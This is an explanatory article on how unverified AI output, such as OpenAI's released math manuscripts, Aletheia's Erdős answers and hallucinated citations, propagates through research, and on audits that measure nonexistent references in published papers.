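# How unverified AI output compounds in research and training data

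## What happens when AI output is reused without being checked

Unverified AI output is text, data, code or a research result that an AI system produced and nobody has checked against evidence independent of that system. A good deal of it is reused. Researchers cite it, mathematicians and programmers build on it, and companies train new models on it, so a mistake in one document can turn up in many others, sometimes long after people have lost track of where it came from.

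The supply of AI output appears to have grown quickly in mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, authors acknowledged using AI in 25% of the mathematics preprints (papers posted before peer review) on arXiv in August 2026, and in 6% they said it had contributed substantially to the research. In April, only 4% had acknowledged any use of AI. Some of that rise may reflect a greater willingness to disclose AI use.

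### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, grouped into 372 families of related results. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, while experts often need months or years to review a major result.

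Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The theorem and its proof are written as code, and Lean checks that every step follows from axioms, definitions and theorems it has already accepted. If the code passes, the theorem as written in the code holds, whether a person or a model wrote the proof. For the other results, readers had only the model's prose. OpenAI disclosed this and described the manuscripts as raw research data. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes the repository's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

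The difference matters most to people who want to use a result. A mathematician who uses one of these theorems as a lemma (a stepping stone in her own proof) inherits any errors in it. If the theorem has a Lean proof, she only has to check that the theorem in the code is the one she needs, which is far less work than reading the proof. Otherwise, she has to go through the whole argument or trust it.

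Within a day, an error of this kind was found in the collection itself. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. The error broke an argument in one manuscript and, with it, the construction that two dependent papers used. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying what depended on what. Reports differ on who found the problem. OpenAI credits an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae, following *Scientific American*, credits outside experts.

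Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he was not surprised to see an error cascade and that he expected more. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he also thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. OpenAI had come closer to doing this with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a much smaller release. Its staff helped formalise those proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness.

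Outside checking has been patchy. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area and found seven relevant and just one formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the collection to prove right or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries about the part without Lean verification. Some of the papers are hard to check. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee says a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. Lee also asked ChatGPT about the release, and it called at least one of the high-profile results a serious hallucination. That verdict is also unverified AI output, so it doesn't establish that the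 result is wrong unless somebody finds the faulty step.

A Lean proof may not match the paper published with it. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem therefore probably holds, but anyone who reuses an intermediate step from the paper may be relying on something that Lean has never checked.

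By contrast, OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof of a later claim, about the Yang–Mills theory in physics, while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. This keeps others from reusing the proof, but it also keeps anyone outside the committee from finding errors in it.

### How many plausible answers survive expert checking

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives a full count for one system. In December 2025 the team, most of whose engineers work at Google DeepMind, ran an agent called Aletheia on 700 conjectures by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. These were all the conjectures then listed as open in a public database kept by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. Aletheia has a built-in verifier, which is a person, program or model that decides which outputs to keep. In this case it is an AI component that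 reads proofs in ordinary language. Human mathematicians graded the outputs it kept.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems on which the team ran the agent | 700 |
| Answers that passed the agent's own verifier | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could mark as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the problem Erdős meant | 13 |
| Seemingly new solutions | 4 |

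Of the 200 graded answers, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed, although all of them had passed a machine check. Another 12 of the 212 answers that passed were too ambiguous to grade. The mathematicians did not grade the 488 answers that the verifier rejected, so it is unknown how many of those were good. For that reason among others, 13 out of 700 is a poor measure of how often Aletheia can prove something.

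Another 50 answers were valid proofs of the wrong statement. Aletheia did not have the conventions laid out on Bloom's site, so it confused different valid readings of technical terms and often settled on one that made the problem trivial. For Problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial problem that the site had copied accurately from a paper by Erdős, but Erdős had misstated his own problem in that paper. Lean would not catch errors like these, because the proofs are valid.

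The slowest part of the work was finding out whether somebody had already solved each problem. In five of the 13 cases, Aletheia had found a published solution. In four more, it had worked out its own solution, but the human auditors then found an earlier one. That left four new solutions, two of which settle only part of a problem, and the experts judged that none of the four amounts to a research paper. The count of new solutions had once been as high as nine, and it fell only because of literature searches, not because anyone found a mathematical mistake.

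Even experts can disagree about whether an AI's answer is correct. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first answer to problem 1051. Four accepted it, and one rejected it because the model cited "standard comparison theorems" at an important point without spelling them out. They still disagreed after debating it.

These figures describe one agent at the end of 2025. Models have improved a good deal since, and it would be a mistake to apply the 68.5% to OpenAI's October release. Experts are still needed, though. In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) concedes that for such problems "correctness is hard to establish without expert review." The company first claimed six solutions and then withdrew one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*.

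### Three routes into later work

Error propagation happens when an error in one piece of work passes into later work that uses it. The later work can cite the earlier work, build on it or use it to train a model. Error amplification happens when the number of errors or their effect grows from one step to the next.

When a later author cites an unchecked claim, readers may count two sources where there is only one. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, and other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website listing the problems, objected that "open" on his site means only that he personally knows of no solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed.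 Those who repeated the claim had at most checked whether it looked right, without looking up whether the problems had already been solved.

Aletheia's results are a milder example. The February 2026 version of the study counts four new solutions and nine old ones. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics that appeared months later, gives five new and eight old, presumably from an earlier version. The discrepancy does little harm, but the old numbers are still in circulation.

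In *construction*, someone uses the flawed work as a component, such as a lemma, a dataset or a piece of code. OpenAI's two dependent manuscripts are the example. A proof that depends on a false claim is invalid, while an argument that only cites the claim in passing may still be sound.

A developer can also train a model on the flawed work, either on purpose, as synthetic data (training data that a model generated), or by collecting it along with everything else on the web. The model may then repeat the error to any number of users without citing a source. Feng and colleagues raise a similar danger, which they call "subconscious plagiarism", where a model reproduces a result from its training data without attribution. They do not show that this happened in their own cases. OpenAI put its 722 manuscripts under an open-source licence, so copying them into a training set would take little effort.

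In practice, the routes differ in how well they preserve provenance, a record of where text, data or a result came from and how someone checked it. A reader can trace a citation to its source, and a publisher can use a list of dependencies to find which other papers to recall when one fails. Training usually destroys this record, so errors spread this way are the hardest to correct afterwards.

### Random and shared errors

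The value of a check depends on why the error occurred. A random error is a slip that the checker has no particular tendency to repeat. A wrong sign is usually a random error, and a second careful reader has a fair chance of catching it. A shared error occurs because the producer and the checker both relied on the same bad source, lacked the same information or learned from the same data.

The Erdős study has plausible examples of shared error. Aletheia wrote its answers without access to Bloom's conventions, and a verifier that also lacked them would accept the same misreading. In problem 75, the shared error came from Erdős himself, and the team discovered it only when it consulted outside experts. It is unknown how many of the 137 flawed answers got through because the solver and verifier belonged to one agent, but the same weakness could undermine any filter in which a model judges a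 model's output.

### Two illustrations in arithmetic

The inputs below are invented. They illustrate how errors could accumulate and do not estimate how often they do.

Take first a single project that runs through n steps, all of which have to be right. If each step is right with probability p and nobody repairs anything along the way, the whole chain is right with probability

p × p × … × p = pⁿ.

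If a worker gets each step right with probability p, the chance of completing n steps without an error is pⁿ. At p = 0.95, a 20-step project is finished correctly about 36% of the time, and at p = 0.99, about 82%. The formula makes strong assumptions: errors at different steps are independent, p stays the same throughout, and no later step catches an earlier mistake. If errors cluster, so that some projects go wrong at many steps and others at none, more projects finish correctly than pⁿ predicts. Whether real AI agents behave like this has to be measured.

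The second illustration concerns what happens after publication. Suppose that other people reuse each flawed work m times, and that a check catches a share d of the flawed results before they go any further. Each flawed work then has on average

R = m(1 − d)

flawed successors. Epidemiologists use a number of the same kind for the people whom one patient infects. With m = 3 and d = 0.5, R is 1.5, and the flawed works multiply: the tenth generation has about 58 of them for every one at the start. With d = 0.8, R is 0.6 and the line dies out. The expected total, counting the first flawed work, is 1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + … = 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5.

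The tipping point is R = 1, where d = 1 − 1/m. To keep R below 1, a check has to catch more than two thirds of the errors with three reuses, and more than 90% with ten. Results that are reused more often therefore need better checking.

This formula also assumes independence and constant rates, and it leaves out later corrections. OpenAI's sign error shows why corrections matter. The error spread to two dependent papers before release, so R = 2 for the first generation, but the company then withdrew all three papers within a day.

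Independence matters even more when somebody adds a second check. In the earlier example, m = 3 and d = 0.5. If a second checker also catches half the errors, and its misses are unrelated to the first checker's, the two together catch 75%, R falls from 1.5 to 0.75, and the errors die out. If the second checker misses exactly the same errors as the first, d stays at 0.5 and the errors keep multiplying, even though every work has passed two reviews.

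## A paper that was never written and the articles that cite it

A nonexistent reference is a citation to a work that nobody wrote. The error is easy to follow from one article to the next, because nobody who repeats it can have read the source and the supposed author can usually tell at once that the citation is false.

In December 2025 Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh who also edits a journal, came across a submitted manuscript that cited a paper attributed to him, "Education governance and datafication". The manuscript listed it as a 2021 article in the *European Educational Research Journal*, volume 20, pages 279–296. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) says he never wrote the paper, though he has published in that journal and works on all three subjects in the title.

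A web search turned up the same title, this time as a 2022 article by Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva in *Education and Information Technologies*. The two have written together, but never for that journal. Williamson then looked in Google Scholar, Google's search engine for academic writing, where the paper had its own entry. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at the library of Singapore Management University, reports in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that this entry showed 43 citations. Tay had learnt of it from a post on the social network Bluesky.

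Both versions look like hallucinated citations, which are nonexistent references produced by a language model. Their appearance doesn't prove that a model produced them, because people were citing nonexistent papers long before chatbots existed.

### How a citation index gives a missing paper an entry

A citation index counts how often scholarly works cite one another. Tay describes the process in four steps. The index collects documents, mostly journal articles and conference papers. A program extracts the reference list from each one. It tries to match every reference to a work already in the database. Finally, it adds up the matches to produce the citation count that readers see.

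Matching references to papers is the difficult step because authors' initials vary, editors abbreviate journal names, and people mistype years. If the program requires exact agreement, real papers lose citations. If it is too lenient, it credits papers that nobody cited. Data School's *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (2026), a study of references in Dutch research, for example, counted two titles as the same if they were 90% similar. If similarity means the share of characters that agree, a version of the 37-character title "Education governance and datafication" with three wrong letters would pass, but one that ended in "digitalisation" would not.

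When a reference matches no document in its index, Google Scholar often creates a citation-only record from the reference lists of the citing papers. The record has the word "CITATION" before the title, no abstract, and usually no link to a text. Its author, title and year are whatever the citing papers gave. The record still accumulates citations, which is its main purpose.

Such records are useful because Google Scholar has no copy of many real works, such as print-only books and articles behind paywalls its software cannot get past. Without the records, citations to these works would go uncounted. Tay's blog posts have records because scholars have cited them. He guesses that Google Scholar creates a record only once several documents cite the same thing.

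The record of an obscure printed book looks just like the record of a paper that does not exist. Many researchers assume that anything in Google Scholar is real, according to Information Matters, and 43 citations would reassure most of them.

OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar are free databases that many AI research tools search. As far as Tay can tell, they show only references they can match to a work they already hold, so a nonexistent paper gets no entry. Web of Science and Scopus, the best-known commercial indexes, let users search unmatched references, but through a separate feature that few people know about.

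Leaving out unmatched references solves only part of the problem. A lenient matching program may attach an invented reference to a real paper with a similar title, giving that paper a false citation. A real work with its own identifier in the database can also be AI-written, with a reference list full of nonexistent papers.

### When a chatbot looks for the paper

Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-5.2 Instant, to find the paper. It answered confidently that the paper existed and pointed to another journal's web page for an article that cited the paper.

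Searching for a real paper's title returns the publisher's page and articles that cite the paper, while searching for a nonexistent paper's title returns only the citing articles. If the chatbot accepts any page with the full reference on it as confirmation, it will give the same answer in both cases. To tell them apart, it would have to look for signs that the paper doesn't exist, such as a journal table of contents that doesn't list it or a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) that leads somewhere else. Librarians check references this way, and Tay is unsure whether chatbots could learn to.

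The paid version, GPT-5.2 with thinking, sometimes recognised the reference as fake, but only because it found the Bluesky post that had exposed it. Few nonexistent references ever get such a public correction. With other prompts, the model reached other conclusions. One librarian informally tested one reference on models from late 2025, so the results can't establish a failure rate, especially for newer systems.

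Google Scholar blocks most automated visitors, so chatbots rarely see the citation-only record. The details spread instead through reference managers, academic social networks and library search systems. Some publishing platforms link every reference to the reader's library catalogue. For a nonexistent paper, the link can open what looks like a normal catalogue entry, with an offer to order a copy. Every new citing article adds another page that later searches can find.

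Tools that search a fixed collection of papers can avoid most of this. In one design that Tay describes, every passage in the collection has an identifier, and the model puts only an identifier beside each claim. An ordinary program, not a language model, checks that the identifier belongs to a passage the search returned, then replaces it with the full reference from the database. The model never writes an author, title or year, so it cannot make one up. It can still produce an unfaithful citation, which cites a real work that does not support the claim. Tay knows of no method that catches all of those.

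### Two cases from before language models

Pieter Kroonenberg, a retired professor of statistics at Leiden, was reading an Elsevier journal's instructions for authors when he noticed a reference to "The art of writing a scientific article", by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton. The first author's name was almost the same as a former colleague's. Kroonenberg could not find the paper. The reference listed it in volume 163 of a journal, dated 2000, but the only journal with a similar name had started in 2002. Elsevier had made up the reference to show authors how to format one. Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, found 398 works in Web of Science that cited it.

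Nearly 90% of the articles citing the made-up reference were conference papers, and almost two thirds of those had appeared in Procedia, a series of proceedings that Elsevier publishes. Anne-Wil Harzing, who studies academic publishing, found the reason in a conference template, a document laid out as an article with sample text for authors to overwrite. The sample text ended with the made-up reference, and some authors had evidently forgotten to delete it. Procedia had published nearly 85,000 papers since 2009, and fewer than 0.5% of them contained the reference, so even a rare oversight produced hundreds of citations.

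Harzing also looked at the 20 most-cited works on the list and could open 12 of them. Three listed the phantom but never mentioned it in the text, as one would expect of a leftover. Eight used it to support an unrelated statement. She suspects that numbered references are partly to blame, perhaps together with a bug in the typesetting software. If the leftover stays at the top of the reference list, it becomes reference 1, and any sentence that cites reference 1 appears to cite the phantom. The phantom was first in six of the 12 papers. In *The phantom reference strikes again*, Harzing (2019) put the count above 500 and found eight more journal articles that used the phantom to support unrelated statements, six of which also had it as number 1.

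So most of these papers got the phantom reference from the template, and their authors didn't need to copy it from one another. New citations fell after Elsevier stopped publishing the two Procedia series that had contained most of them, but journal articles kept citing the nonexistent paper at about the same rate.

Copying from one article to the next is harder to observe. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2003) used misprints to estimate it. If many articles cite a paper with the same wrong page number, most of them probably copied the reference from one another. Tay reports their estimate that only about 20% of the people who cite a paper have read it.

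In its simplest form, the estimate is the number of distinct misprints divided by the number of all misprints. Suppose that a share r of the people who cite a paper take the reference from the original, and that each of them makes a new misprint with probability m. Everyone else copies the reference from an earlier article, mistakes included. Let f be the share of all citations that contain a misprint. A citation can have one because somebody working from the original slipped, or because somebody copied a faulty reference, so

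f = rm + (1 − r)f,

which gives f = m. Among N citations there are then Nm misprints in all, but only Nrm of them are new. Dividing the second number by the first leaves r.

As an invented example, if 200 citations of a paper contain misprints and there are 40 different misprints among them, then r = 40/200 = 20%, and the other 160 are repeats. It barely changes the result if copyists also make misprints of their own. If everyone makes a new misprint 1% of the time and r is 20%, the ratio of different misprints to total misprints is 20.8%.

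The weakest step is inferring that people who copied a reference did not read the paper. Many people read a paper and then paste the reference from someone else's list because it is quicker. The ratio only estimates how many people took the reference from the original, and the share who read the paper could be much higher.

Some repeated misprints also don't come from copying other articles. Two people can make the same slip independently, and a database with a wrong page number can pass it to everyone who downloads the reference. Both make copying between articles look more common than it is. Other errors can have the opposite effect. Harzing noticed stray versions of her phantom that may have come from typists at Web of Science, and every such slip counts as a new misprint although no author made it. The calculation also assumes that copyists choose at random among the earlier citations,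 but they probably copy from a few well-known articles.

### Copied, invented or wrongly matched

Three explanations have been proposed for the 43 citations of Williamson's nonexistent paper. People may have copied the reference from one another, language models may have invented it repeatedly, or Google Scholar may have grouped different references together.

Tay found signs that people had started the false reference. Google Scholar dated one of the citing papers to 2019 and another to 2021, before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. But he wrote that the citing papers came from very poor sources, so even their dates might be wrong.

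The two early dates, 2019 and 2021, are probably misleading. A reader checked the list, which by then had 44 entries, and posted the results in a comment under Tay's article. The reader could follow up 41 of the citing works, and all dated from 31 December 2023 or later, most from 2025. The 2019 citation seems to have been to a different, real work by one of the two authors. The journal's own records indicate that the paper dated 2021 was submitted in 2025. This was one person's informal check, but Tay had no other evidence that the reference was older than ChatGPT.

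Simple copying is unlikely to be the main cause because, according to the same comment, the 41 works contained at least 30 different versions of the reference. Nine cited nonexistent Routledge books, with various subtitles and years. Four cited entries in an Oxford encyclopedia of education, each with a different made-up DOI. Only three stood out as identical, and they all cited the supposed article in *Education and Information Technologies*.

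The misprint ratio is useful here, even though there was no original to take the reference from. The 41 citations contain at least 30 versions of the reference, so at least 73% of the citations introduced a new version and at most 27% repeated an earlier one. Harzing's phantom shows the opposite pattern, with almost all of the 398 works citing it in the same form. People who copy a reference sometimes get a page number wrong, but they don't usually change an article into a book.

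Dirk Spennemann studied the reference on a larger scale in 2026. He collected 137 papers that cited some form of it and found duplicates in nearly 30% of cases. That is close to what the reader's count implies, though the two samples probably overlap. According to Digital Humanities Now's summary, *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, he concluded that such references are predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords.

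This fits with how language models write. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of invalid citations, explains that a model produces a reference one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, following patterns in its training data, and that references are easy to imitate because their format is rigid. *What has ChatGPT read?* (2023) examined references on archaeology and cultural heritage that ChatGPT had invented, and found that most combined the names of real researchers in those fields with fragments of real titles. Williamson writes about education, governance and datafication, so a model generating a source on all three could easily put his name to a paper with that title.

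Language models can also invent the same thing in separate conversations, so an invention can turn up in many places without anyone copying it. 404 Media's *The AI Ghosts Contaminating Academic Publishing* describes a preprint by researchers at Samsung and the University of Warsaw about experts who do not exist. Language models repeatedly give the same names when asked for an expert in a given field, and some of these names appear as co-authors on hundreds of AI-generated papers, articles and books.

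Spennemann tested the idea on Williamson's reference by examining ten AI-generated essays on datafication and school governance. Most of their references were genuine or partly accurate, but 9.2% were hallucinated. One of the hallucinated references exactly matched the most common version of the nonexistent paper, though no author had copied it from a reference list.

That is good evidence that a model can supply the reference without human help, but weaker evidence that the model invented it from scratch. The topic of the essays already contained "datafication" and "governance", two of the three main words in the title. Spennemann also presents his results as showing that AI with web access still fabricates references, and a model with web access may have found this one online. A better test would be to run a model many times without web access, on prompts that avoid the words of the title,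 and count how often the paper comes up. When Spennemann asked ChatGPT how it generates citations, it described piecing together plausible references from learned patterns. That may well be right, but a model's account of its own workings is also unverified.

Models may also have learnt the false reference from their training data. Tay thinks this unlikely, because errors of this kind make up a tiny part of the data, but he knows of no study that has tested it. He suggests checking whether nonexistent references known to predate language models appear more often in the models' output than in the literature. Harzing's phantom reference would be an obvious one to test.

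Loose matching, the last of the three explanations, accounts for the citation count but not for the false references themselves. Google Scholar seems to have grouped about 30 different invented references under one title, so the count of 43 covers all of them, and no single version was cited nearly that often. Google Scholar also kept counting at least one false reference after the citing paper's authors had removed it in a revision on arXiv.

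The evidence suggests that most of the citations came from language models repeatedly inventing the reference, that some were copied, and that a matching program made the result look like one well-cited paper. It is still unclear how much of the repetition came through web search, because a chatbot that found the title online and filled in a new journal would produce the same variety of versions as one that made up the whole reference. One reference also can't show how common the problem is. Tay wrote that nobody yet had good data on how far AI had raised the number of nonexistent references, and Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, have since tried to measure it across whole archives of papers.

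The source of an error affects how to stop it. Elsevier could remove the sample reference from its template so that authors couldn't leave it in their manuscripts by mistake. If people were copying Williamson's reference from one another, correcting the citing articles would stop the copying. But if language models keep inventing it, new versions will appear even after Google has deleted the record and every journal has issued a correction, so somebody has to check the references in each new manuscript.

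Journals rarely check that cited works exist. Tay says that reviewers concentrate on a paper's methods and arguments, while copy editors look at the format of its references. Where journals use automated checks, these usually test whether a DOI works, so an invented reference with no DOI passes. Williamson caught one because the author who cited it had submitted the paper to a journal he edits. Better-known publishers also miss invented references, since the works on the reader's list included a paper in the engineering library IEEE Xplore and a book from CRC Press.

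A false reference can cause trouble even for people who never repeat it. Tay has since described how a researcher may cite an article that looks sound, and the journal may then retract that article because its references were fabricated.

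## Audits of nonexistent references in published papers

In 2026, several teams looked up every entry in the reference lists of many papers to find out how common nonexistent references are. Their totals range from a few hundred to almost 150,000.

### Counting above an old baseline

In one of the largest audits, Zhao and colleagues collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dated 2020 to 2025. Most of the papers came from three preprint servers: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The rest were a random tenth of recent papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal articles.

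A program extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in a combined copy of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, allowing for small differences in spelling. This matched 95.1% of the references. Many of the others were not academic works or had badly extracted titles. A language model removed the non-academic items and repaired the bad titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. The team then searched Google Scholar for those.

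The references that still had no match included both invented works and real ones missing from the databases. The unmatched share had been roughly constant until late 2022, so Zhao's team treated that level as the ordinary error rate and counted anything above it as hallucinated, rather than sorting the references one by one. In a hypothetical example, if 10 in every 1,000 references had no match in 2021 and 14 had none in 2025, the estimate would be four hallucinated citations per 1,000, but the method would not identify which of the 14 they were.

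Subtracting the baseline removes errors that stay constant over time. The estimate would still be misleading if matching had become harder for another reason, such as the newest works not yet being in the databases. The team reports that its sensitivity tests gave consistent results. Some evidence also suggests that language models are responsible. Research areas whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing have higher rates (a correlation of 0.44), and the same holds for individual papers.

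| Source of papers | Estimated share of references hallucinated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

SSRN has by far the highest rate, but PubMed Central is so much larger that it accounts for nearly two thirds of the monthly total. Zhao's team estimates 146,932 hallucinated citations across the four sources for all of 2025, assuming that the trends up to August continued through December.

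The increase in nonexistent references is mainly in papers with a few bad references among many good ones. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points over the period, while the share with half or more unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. It looks as though authors are accepting some of a chatbot's suggestions without looking them up. These authors also tend to be less experienced. On arXiv, they had published 62% fewer earlier papers than comparable authors.

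### How many get past moderators and journals

arXiv's moderators screen submissions before posting them. Zhao and colleagues had access to 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected, and found hallucinated citations at 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, they estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references pass moderation. If both figures describe the same period, the rejected manuscripts held only about 6% of all references, so rejecting them could not remove most of the false ones. Moderators do not set out to check reference lists anyway. They probably turn these papers away for other faults that tend to come with invented references.

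To see what journals catch, the team took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and checked their published versions in PubMed Central. Those versions still contained 85.3% of the hallucinated citations. Rates were markedly lower in journals in the top tenth by scientific impact and markedly higher in the bottom tenth, with no clear pattern in between.

Multiplying 78.8% by 85.3%, which gives about two thirds, is not a valid way to estimate the share of nonexistent references that get through both stages. The first figure covers arXiv, and the second covers biology preprints from another server, which has its own screening. The second also leaves out every preprint that no journal published, so it doesn't measure how many false references disappeared because a journal rejected the whole paper.

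### Why an invention that spreads may drop out of the count

In the Google Scholar step, Zhao's team accepted a reference as valid if the search returned either a clear match or consistent evidence that several papers had cited a work with the same title. The second rule keeps real works from being counted as nonexistent when Google Scholar lists them only as citations.

But a nonexistent work that several papers have cited meets the same condition. If a chatbot invents a title and one author cites it, the reference has no match and adds to the estimate. If ten authors cite it, Google Scholar may show a work with ten citations, and the audit may leave out all ten references. The audit could well have missed Ben Williamson's nonexistent paper, which had 43 citations. It therefore counts new inventions better than the copies that follow.

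Nobody knows how many references this removes. Duplicates were common among the citations of Williamson's paper, but that paper attracted attention because it had spread, so the usual share of duplicates is probably lower.

Zhao's team separately tracked references that match no known publication but already appear in Google Scholar as references in other papers. The rate of these references has risen steeply since 2024 in all four sources. Some may be real but obscure works, but a sudden increase in such works is implausible, so much of the growth probably consists of false references that now have citation-only records. Anyone who looks up a title in Google Scholar to check that it exists is a little more likely each year to find a record of a nonexistent work.

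### A much smaller count from the same archive

In May 2026 *The Lancet* published an audit led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, covering almost 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026. University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles* reports 4,046 nonexistent references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* gives 4,406, evidently with two digits swapped.

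About one paper in 2,828 had at least one nonexistent reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The sharpest rise began in mid-2024, as it did in Zhao's data. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that 91% of the affected papers had only one or two such references, while 246 had three or more. The rate was 57% higher in review articles, which other researchers rely on to summarise a field.

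Both audits cover PubMed Central, so their rates should be comparable. Papers in Zhao's sample average about 51 references, so a rate of 0.27% means roughly 1,400 hallucinated citations per 10,000 papers. That is about 27 times the 51 per 10,000 papers that Topaz's team found at the end of 2025.

The main reason is probably that Topaz's team checked only references with a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives each article it lists. This left out 28.5 million of the 125.6 million references. A reference to a paper that nobody wrote should not have such a number, so the audit skipped the references most likely to be invented. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, describe the condition differently, as a PubMed identifier or a DOI.

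Identifiers had been attached to 4,046 nonexistent references. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article suggested that lenient matching by publishers' or PubMed Central's software had added many of these identifiers. The same commenter searched reference lists for works listing both "J. Doe" and "J. Smith" as authors and found more than 300 suspicious articles. One was a materials science paper with at least nine apparently invented references. The *Lancet* audit did not cover it because PubMed does not list the journal.

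The restriction could account for the whole gap. It excluded 23% of the references. If nearly all the hallucinated references were in that group, about 1.2% of the group would have to be hallucinated to match Zhao's overall rate of 0.27%. A rate that high is plausible, but nobody has checked it.

The two teams also required different evidence. Topaz's team counted a reference only if its details did not match its identifier and it could not be found in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar. Zhao's total includes any rise in the share of unmatched references above its earlier level, whatever the cause. The figure of 146,932 is an estimate for one year and four sources, while 4,046 is a count over three years, the first of which had few cases.

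Topaz's figure is best read as a minimum, because his team estimated the method's precision (the share of flagged references that really were nonexistent) but not its recall (the share of nonexistent references that it flagged). Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which produces medical reviews, was uneasy about the use of an AI-assisted method. The team had validated it on 500 records, but she told Retraction Watch that many details were missing. The two audits found the same direction and timing for the rise, but their estimates of its size differ by more than a factor of ten.

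### Counts from computer science conferences

Smaller audits can check each suspicious reference by hand. *GhostCite* used software to screen 2.2 million citations from 56,381 papers at eight conferences on AI and computer security, and the software flagged 2,530. Sixteen people then spent about a month checking these and confirmed that 739 were invalid. No one could find the cited work for 603 of them, and the other 136 gave the wrong title for a real paper.

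At least one invalid citation appeared in 1.07% of the papers. The yearly share stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.61% in 2025. Untraceable references were already appearing at a steady rate in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT, which supports Zhao's use of a baseline.

Computational linguistics conferences show a steeper rise. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found hallucinated citations in nearly 300 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the field's main conferences. Twenty were from 2024 and 275 from 2025, or roughly 0.3% and 2.6% of each year's papers, going by the numbers of citations the team extracted. The true numbers may be higher, since the team checked by hand only the references its software had flagged.

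In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) estimate that in 2025 about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and at USENIX Security had at least two hallucinated references. The GhostCite team covered both conferences and found far fewer papers with even one invalid citation. At USENIX Security, it found them in 0.57% of papers over six years.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from definitions. Russinovich's team also counted references with real titles but substantially wrong author lists, while GhostCite's software compared only titles. It would therefore miss a reference in which a model gave a real title but made up the authors. The teams also confirmed their cases differently, since Russinovich's team used an automated search of databases and the web and describes its cases as "likely" hallucinated, whereas the GhostCite team searched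 for each one by hand.

### Detectors that flag real papers

In early 2026, a preprint claimed that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced to a source. Its author, İlter, later withdrew the claim. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), he rechecked the same surveys and found that none of the 939 citations he had classified as phantoms was invented.

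The phantom references came from errors in his software. It extracted references from PDF files, where text often runs together, and its rule for recognising a DOI captured some of the text that followed. Looking up the overlong DOI then failed, even though the cited paper existed. The software also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers.

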